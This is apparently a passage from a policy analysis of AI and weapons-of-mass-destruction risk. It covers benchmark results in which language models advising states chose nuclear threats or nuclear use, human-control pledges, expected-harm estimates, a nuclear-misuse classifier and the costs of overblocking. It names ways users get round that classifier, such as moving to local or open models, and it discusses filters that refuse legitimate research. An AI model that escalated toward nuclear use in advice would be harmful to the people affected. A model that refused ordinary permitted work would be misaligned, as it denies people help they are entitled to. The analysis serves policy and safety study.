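| How far to escalate a crisis | 76 | A nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model | 43% |
| Whether to join an arms control agreement | 25 | Refusal in 41–72% of answers | 65% |
| How to respond to another state's nuclear programme | 25 | Mostly a middle level of intervention | 63% |
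| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | Not to seek them in at least 99% of answers | 99% |

The models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9% of its escalation answers, and Claude never did. They chose to threaten nuclear use much more often. GLM, a Chinese model, did so in 22% of its answers.

On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes took them into account. Three models chose these actions more often when the scenario included added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM.

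The models' inconsistency is more worrying than the average rates. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the same model might give the opposite advice if asked again. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

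Jensen and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which models played out a crisis over several turns. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries and found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Payne had models lead opposing states and found that the norm against nuclear use did not restrain them. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

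The more decisions a model makes in a crisis, the more chances it has to choose nuclear use. If it had a 1.9% chance of doing so at each of 20 independent decisions, it would have about a 32% chance of doing so at least once. Decisions in a real crisis depend on one another, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a low rate on single questions is not very reassuring.

### What the simulations can show about governments

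These experiments are weak evidence about how governments would behave. A real leader has advisers and allies, can ask for more information, and may die in the war. The benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. In an earlier US-China wargame without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

The fixed choices also limit the results. In a small sample where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. All 14 of those arms control responses proposed cooperating under certain conditions, so the high refusal rates in the main test probably make the models look less cooperative than they are.

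The simulations are better evidence about whether a model would be a reliable adviser. A military version with its own instructions and secret data might behave differently, so it would need its own tests. Newer models have replaced some of those in the benchmark. But if staff use a model whose advice changes this easily, keeping a human in charge of the final decision doesn't solve the problem, because the model may already have influenced which options that person sees.

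### The case that AI adds little danger

Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, argues in another essay for the Federation of American Scientists that many uses of AI in NC3 carry little extra risk. American warning systems are already highly automated, and he thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with today's risk. AI could also combine sensor data with records of past launches, which might help officers recognise a harmless launch.

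Long also notes that American presidents already have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, and that putting the same information on a tablet might change little. American analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite images for targeting, which he says has not produced risky results so far. Machine learning might even prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) also lists benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

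Automation in nuclear command predates modern AI. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch without further orders from Soviet leaders once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met. Perimetr never started a war, but Long thinks it shows why some governments might want AI to decide whether to launch. A leader who trusts neither a successor nor the generals might prefer to have a machine retaliate after the leader's death.

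These arguments are convincing for maintenance and fairly convincing for warning, provided that people have time to check the system's output. They are weaker on tracking, where AI could threaten deterrence by working as intended. A leader's sole authority to launch is also limited protection, because a leader with false information can start a war by mistake.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet reviewed in July 2026, lists their statements. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed only on human control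 over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise is stronger because "informing" could include warning systems and advice.

The Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in 2026. In the same year, Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. India and Pakistan have also supported the principle.

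These governments have not agreed on what human control requires. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. Inspectors can measure uranium, but to check what an AI system does, they would need access to some of a country's most secret software, which the country could change after they left.

Promises of human control over nuclear decisions also leave out much of conventional war. SIPRI (2026) reports that the United States supports human control over nuclear decisions but asks for "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. A conventional attack on a nuclear site could therefore start a nuclear crisis without breaking these promises.

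In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The nonbinding resolution demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies that rule out AI starting a decision to use nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear state voted for it. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

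France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement with Britain and the United States, says the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits and repeats the three governments' promise of human control. The resolution does mention benefits for verifying disarmament, but none for NC3. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia considered a UN debate premature before the nuclear states had discussed the subject among themselves, and that China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear states. Pakistan said the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how countries manage and disclose their systems.

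The United States opposed a separate, broader resolution on military AI, citing concern about "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France did not oppose it.

The nuclear states have continued to resist outside pressure. The 2026 NPT review conference dropped its wording on human control and then failed. On 4 December 2026 the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting.

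### How this danger compares with proliferation

| | Nuclear war between existing powers | A new nuclear state | A terrorist nuclear device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | None | Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa | None |
| Possible harm | Up to hundreds of millions of direct deaths, with famine possible | None at once, but a war could follow | One explosion in a city |
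| Main uses of AI | Warning, advice, tracking and cyberattacks | Design, purchasing and concealment | Planning a theft or attack |
| Who can reduce the risk | Mainly the nuclear states | Inspectors, exporters, allies and AI companies | Nuclear site operators, police and AI companies |

Judging by history, a new nuclear state is more likely to emerge than existing powers are to fight a nuclear war, but the war would do far more immediate harm. The relative danger from AI depends on how much AI changes each risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing powers have a 0.5% chance of fighting a nuclear war in any year and that AI raises this by a fifth, or 0.1 percentage points. Suppose AI also adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance that a new nuclear state emerges, and that such a state has a 3% chance of eventually fighting a nuclear war. Each year, this second effect would add 0.03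 percentage points to the chance of an eventual nuclear war, though the war might come decades later.

In this example, AI adds about three times as much risk through the existing nuclear powers as through proliferation, even before allowing for the existing powers' larger arsenals. If AI raised their risk of war by only a twentieth, proliferation would add more risk. Nobody has measured these effects, so the view that existing powers are the main danger rests mostly on the fact that their arsenals are larger and already exist.

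Long gives another reason to rank war above proliferation. He thinks AI is unlikely to change who gets nuclear weapons, because most countries lack the test data AI would need to help with design. That argument has little bearing on whether AI could help a state hide its programme. Proliferation could also make a war through AI-assisted tracking more likely, because a new nuclear state with only ten launchers would have more reason than a large power to fear a first strike.

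AI companies' weapons safeguards hardly affect the danger of war between existing nuclear powers. A filter that blocks questions about uranium enrichment cannot correct errors in a warning system that a military built with its own secret data. Safeguards against hacking and fake videos could help with two of the pathways, but a government can avoid them by building its own tools or using an open model.

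Companies have more influence when a military wants to use their models. The experts who met in February suggested that companies refuse to let their systems have launch authority. The Federation of American Scientists cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense as an example of tension between companies and governments. Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government refused any restrictions. A company can withdraw its model in such a dispute, but it cannot stop a nuclear state from finding another.

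## Where safety and policy effort should go

Additional effort should go where it would prevent the most harm. That depends on the available remedies as well as the size of the danger, so the largest risk may not be the best target. War between existing nuclear powers may be the worst outcome that AI makes more likely, but an AI company has few ways to prevent it. It might do more good by reducing a smaller danger that involves its own products.

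### Three risks in the same units

The expected-harm formula puts very different dangers on one scale. In the example below, the figure of 64 million deaths comes from the epidemic equation, assuming a disease with an R0 of 2, a 1% fatality rate and no effort to slow its spread. All the other inputs are invented.

| Risk | What AI adds to the yearly chance | Harm if it happens | Added expected deaths |
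|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic attack | 0.01 percentage points | 64 million deaths | 6,400 |
| Terrorist nuclear device | 0.0001 percentage points | 100,000 deaths | 0.1 |
| New nuclear state | 1 percentage point | A 0.1% yearly chance, for 30 years, of a war that kills 10 million | 3,000 |

Estimating expected deaths from a new nuclear state takes an extra step, because its emergence kills nobody. A 0.1% annual chance of war adds up to roughly 3% over thirty years. Multiplying a 1% chance that one year of AI help produces such a state by the 3% chance of war and 10 million deaths per war gives 3,000 expected deaths. That figure is for one year of AI help, but any deaths could occur at any time in the following three decades.

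States account for almost all of the estimated nuclear risk. If the analysis counts only terrorists, the estimated pandemic risk rises from about twice the nuclear risk to 64,000 times as large. AI companies mostly write their weapons thresholds with individuals and small groups in mind, so they focus on the part of the nuclear problem where AI adds the least risk.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the order of the pandemic and the new state.

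| Change to one input | Pandemic attack | New nuclear state | Terrorist device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400 | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| The pandemic kills 2.5 million | 250 | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| The war kills 100 million | 6,400 | 30,000 | 0.1 |
| AI adds only 0.1 points to the chance of a new state | 6,400 | 300 | 0.1 |
| AI only brings forward by five years a weapon the state would have built anyway | 6,400 | 500 | 0.1 |
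| AI adds 1,000 times as much to the chance of a terrorist device | 6,400 | 3,000 | 100 |

In the example, the pandemic and the new nuclear state carry equal expected harm if the pandemic kills 30 million people. Righetti's central estimate for a virus released by a small group is 2.5 million deaths. But he also thinks AI could raise the yearly chance of such a release by about 0.85 percentage points, 85 times the figure in the example, and his simulation gives an added toll of roughly 12,000 deaths a year. Combining his death toll with the example's probability would therefore greatly understate the pandemic risk.

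The weakest input is the 1 percentage point that AI is assumed to add to the yearly chance of a new nuclear state. Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years, or a 5% chance each year. To add 1 point, AI would have to make one in five of those attempts succeed when it would otherwise have failed, or prompt new attempts. That is possible, but nobody has measured it.

A terrorist nuclear device ranks last under almost any reasonable assumption. To match the risk from a new nuclear state, AI would have to raise the annual probability of a terrorist nuclear explosion by 3 percentage points, which is hard to believe while the nuclear material is guarded.

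### What the next sum of money buys

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $100 million would remove either 2% of the added pandemic risk or 10% of the added risk from a new nuclear state. It would prevent 128 expected deaths if spent on reducing the pandemic risk and 300 if spent on reducing the nuclear risk, so it should go toward the nuclear risk even though that risk is smaller.

Returns also fall as spending rises, because people usually do the cheapest and most effective things first. Suppose instead that each $100 million spent on either danger removes a tenth of its remaining risk. The first $100 million spent on pandemics prevents 640 deaths, the eighth 306 and the ninth 275. The first $100 million spent on the new state prevents 300, so the ninth $100 million should go there rather than to the danger that started out larger.

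Many measures also prevent harm unrelated to AI. If there is a 1% chance each year of a natural pandemic that would kill 15 million people, the expected toll is 150,000 deaths a year. Defences that cut the toll of every pandemic by 1% would then save an average of 1,500 people a year from natural pandemics and 64 from AI-assisted attacks, so the case for them hardly depends on how much AI helps attackers. Similarly, guards at a nuclear site stop thieves whether or not they use AI.

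The Federation of American Scientists divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences, in a formula similar to the one for expected harm. Few of the main measures overlap when sorted by which of these three terms they change.

| Measure | What it lowers | Main risk it addresses | Effect on someone using an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Chance of success | Biological and chemical attacks | Little |
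| Tests by staff with security clearance | Nothing directly, but they show where protection is missing | Nuclear, and secret parts of the others | Testers can examine open models too |
| Guarding nuclear sites and material | Chance of success | Terrorist device, sabotage | Full |
| IAEA safeguards and export controls | Chance of success | New nuclear state | Full |
| DNA synthesis screening | Chance of success | Biological attacks | Full |
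| Pandemic defences | Harm | Epidemics of any origin | Full |
| Diplomacy | Number of attempts | New nuclear state, nuclear war | Full |

"Full" means only that the measure works as well against that person as against anyone else. Bajema and Zarka make eight recommendations that cover much the same range, including stronger public health systems, updated export controls and limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems. They also recommend regular tests of many models against a fixed baseline, training in AI for diplomats, and software that spots suspicious purchases. They do not say which should come first, although they wrote the study for officials who have to set priorities.

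### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented nuclear safeguard on an AI model is a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the US national laboratories, and announced it in August 2025. NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous help from Claude in a secure environment. They used what they learned to list warning signs that separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. They kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier.

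The NNSA couldn't share all its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

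These figures are not conclusive. Together they imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier with no false alarms in 80 tries could still wrongly flag more than 3% of harmless prompts in the long run. Real traffic is also almost entirely harmless. Suppose a million ordinary conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten more come from people who want a weapon. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms along with nine or ten correct ones.

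When Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations in which people asked about nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews many flagged conversations together, identified these as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a company can find it difficult to tell a real nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

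How much harm the classifier prevents depends on who it stops. Under the invented figures, removing all the AI help that terrorists get with a nuclear device would prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year, while removing 1% of the help that a new nuclear state gets would prevent 30. Nearly all of the classifier's value would come from catching government scientists and engineers, although most people would justify it by pointing to terrorists. Those scientists and engineers could switch to a model on their own computers once they suspected the classifier was there.

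Still, the classifier cost little compared with a nuclear programme, and it let a company and a weapons agency work together without exchanging secrets. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

### Protecting material and sites

The Frontier Model Forum has focused its nuclear work on protecting civilian sites. The experts at its 2025 workshops said the two most severe outcomes were theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. Companies can make progress on these risks without access to bomb designs. The Forum now plans to develop shared accounts of how such theft or sabotage might happen, tests that need no classified information, and better ways for AI and nuclear specialists to exchange warnings.

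The question of who should act is unsettled. AI developers could remove sensitive information from a model's training data or block certain requests, though researchers do not yet know how well removal works. Nuclear operators and regulators could publish less about their sites, but people who live near a reactor have good reason to want to know how it is run.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Case Lackner and Kara (2025) drew firmer conclusions from the same workshops. They think the responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community, because nuclear sites differ too much, and keep too much secret, for any AI developer to anticipate every misuse. Anyone can also disable the safeguards on an open model. They want the AI and nuclear security communities to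 hold regular, informal, unattributed meetings, since few people know both fields. For nuclear sites, they recommend better control of data, security plans that cover physical and computer systems together, stronger cyber defences, closer checks on suppliers, and training to help staff resist AI-assisted deception.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, funded the workshops, and a conclusion that places most of the burden on others suits those companies. The argument about open models is still sound, because a reactor operator has to plan for an attacker with a capable, unrestricted model whatever the leading companies do.

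A larger weakness is that this work addresses theft and sabotage, the parts of nuclear risk that outsiders can study, and ignores the risk that a new state builds nuclear weapons. Theft leads to a terrorist device, which is the smallest item in the example. A new nuclear state makes up nearly all of the nuclear total, and a government that enriches its own uranium does not need to steal any.

Computer security matters for both. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (June 2026) reported on American agencies' tests of the model. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The report does not say whether any of these systems held weapons designs. If some did, fixing their vulnerabilities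 might do more to prevent proliferation than any filter on chatbot answers about uranium, because a stolen design could supply the data that public models lack.

### Pandemic defences

Unlike filters, defences against disease limit the harm even when nobody stops the attacker. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the plans of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, and gives priority to measures that work regardless of the pathogen. Protective equipment and indoor air cleaning systems do not depend on identifying the virus, so an attacker cannot get round them by designing an unfamiliar one. Vaccines and drugs usually have to match the disease, and they take longer.

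The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical countermeasures. The name of the strategy proposed in the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* suggests that strong defences could also reduce the number of attempted attacks, because an attacker who expects them to limit the damage has less reason to try. This should work better on a government with a military purpose than on a group that would be satisfied with panic.

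Measures that make an attack harder to carry out still matter, because no defence is complete. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) selects several from a longer list, including removing dangerous information from models, filters for biological design tools, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks on a DNA order's history before a company fills the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* recommends that governments, industry and philanthropists fund research on built-in screening for biological design tools and on ways to limit access to the riskiest ones. Funding this research is sensible because few biological tools have any safeguards.

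### The cost of blocking too much

Filters on biology questions can also do harm, because most people who ask about dangerous viruses are working to fight them. If natural pandemics kill an average of 150,000 people a year, and filters slowed research on vaccines and treatments enough to raise that toll by 1%, the filters would cause an average of 1,500 more deaths a year. If they also removed a tenth of the added risk from pandemic attacks, they would save 640 lives a year. They would have to remove almost a quarter of that risk to prevent as many deaths as they caused. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company cannot assume that refusal is the safe choice.

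Nuclear filters do less harm than virology filters when they block legitimate requests. Anthropic worries that an overcautious model might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework, which would be a real nuisance to students but would not deprive anyone of a vaccine. Companies can therefore be stricter about nuclear weapons than about virology, even if the nuclear danger is smaller.

Overblocking has already happened on a large scale in cybersecurity. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for every customer. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security experts and executives protested, saying the order took good defensive tools from the people who needed them while rivals kept advancing. They also said the models were not uniquely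 good at finding flaws, so attackers had alternatives.

A company can make its safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate research by checking who the user is. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that vetted developers and American government partners would get wider access to its GPT-Rosalind model for work on pandemic preparedness. But vetting favours researchers at well-known institutions in friendly countries, and a respectable employer doesn't rule out misuse, since most of the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases had one.

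Open models limit what safeguards can achieve. Suppose half of would-be attackers use a company's own service, where safeguards stop 90% of them, and the other half use an open model with the safeguards removed. The company then stops 45% of attackers, and fewer as others learn to switch to the open model. Safeguards on the most capable closed models still delay attackers, as long as open models lag behind. How much that delay helps depends on whether anyone uses it to improve screening, stockpile equipment or protect sites.

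### Principles and diplomacy

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts from research, government and the AI industry to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published seven principles that came out of the meeting:

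- AI must protect human survival and never weaken the barriers to using nuclear or biological weapons.
- Decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control.
- AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability.
- Developers must help to anticipate risks, including by assessing new capabilities before release.
- AI used to monitor and verify must meet existing standards of evidence and accountability.
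- Governance must include all countries and share the benefits of AI.
- AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The conference's secretariat, made up of the five authors, adopted the principles. The participants did not vote on them, so the list is weaker evidence of agreement than the size of the meeting suggests.

Under the second principle, governments should introduce new surveillance and command systems only when someone has shown that they lower the risk of nuclear use, a test that few military projects could pass. Under the sixth, limits on dangerous technology should go together with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting it. This matters most for preventing new nuclear states, because an ally's credible promise of protection may do more than any restriction on software. But the principles set no order of priority,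 leave out chemical weapons, and do not specify who would check that developers and governments comply. Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need limits.

The Federation of American Scientists offers more practical options for reducing the danger of nuclear war. It suggests a testing system for AI in nuclear forces, covering how people and machines perform together and how the software fails when an enemy interferes with it. The federation would prioritize safer uses, such as maintenance and verification, and keep them from gradually spreading into launch decisions. It also advises governments to build norms step by step, because private companies lead AI development and an agency modelled on the IAEA may not suit the technology.

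Talks between the United States and China may be easiest to start on biology and chemistry. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a study that found four shared concerns, including cyberattacks that could reach nuclear command systems and AI help with biological and chemical weapons. Shared concerns may not lead to an agreement, but neither government gains anything if AI helps a stranger start an epidemic, whereas each may see an advantage in its own military AI.

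### Biology first, balance, or nuclear work for governments

People who put biology first point to the chance of very high death tolls. 80,000 Hours takes this view, and some large funders have made a similar choice. Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation is completing more than $130 million in grants for resilience to AI. Its four areas are biology, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, and do not include nuclear risk. Britain is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million more in credits and model access instead of cash.

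The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to researchers who will examine whether AI's benchmark scores match real laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. If they find that high scores mean little in practice, funders could redirect far more money than the research cost.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue for a more balanced effort because they think companies and their advisers have focused on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglected chemical weapons, explosives, organised groups and states. Making a nerve agent involves different steps from making a virus, so they want separate tests for nerve agents. They also warn that someone who asks AI about a chemical attack may be practising for a biological one.

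Expected deaths alone give this view limited support. If AI raised the annual chance of a chemical attack that kills 1,000 people by one percentage point, it would add 10 expected deaths a year, compared with 6,400 for the pandemic. The argument about warning signs is better, because it gives companies a reason to watch for chemical misuse even if they care only about pandemics. The argument about neglect is also better, because almost nobody has tested for chemical uplift, and researchers should learn more from a first good trial there than from another one in virology. The point about states is the strongest, because they account for so much of the nuclear total.

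Governments are largely the right ones to prevent new states from getting nuclear weapons, since they hold the secrets and the material, and no company can inspect an enrichment plant or defend an ally. But this works only if governments do the work, and American spending plans are mixed. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) gives the figures below, in millions of dollars.

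| NNSA programme | 2026 | Request for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 20,378 | 27,441 | +35% |
| Nonproliferation and counterterrorism, total | 2,367 | 2,390 | +1% |
| Securing nuclear and radiological material worldwide | 525 | 391 | −26% |
| Removing weapons-usable material from civilian use | 328 | 266 | −19% |
| Safeguards, export reviews and arms control | 212 | 214 | +1% |
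| Research on detection | 809 | 819 | +1% |
| Counterterrorism and emergency response | 531 | 686 | +29% |

The fall in funding for securing material is probably less severe than it looks, because the NNSA says it is still using extra funds from 2026, when Congress gave the programme more than the administration had requested. The rise for weapons is also smaller than 35% in practice, because a separate law provided another $3.9 billion, most of it for use in 2026. But U.S. Department of Energy figures show that the weapons budget would still grow by 42% between 2025 and 2027, while the nonproliferation budget would stay almost the same.

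These sums are far larger than anything spent on AI and biosecurity, but they pay mostly for work that has little to do with AI, and the budget does not show how much goes to testing models. Companies and governments depend on each other most for that testing. Hersman and Nelson propose joint teams whose members have both security clearance and access to the companies' private data, so that they can spot threats neither side would see alone. Such teams could do this work under a voluntary arrangement, created by an executive order of June 2026, that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A developer that relies on the government for nuclear testing could at least publish whether each model was tested and whether the results changed anything, without revealing what the testers found.
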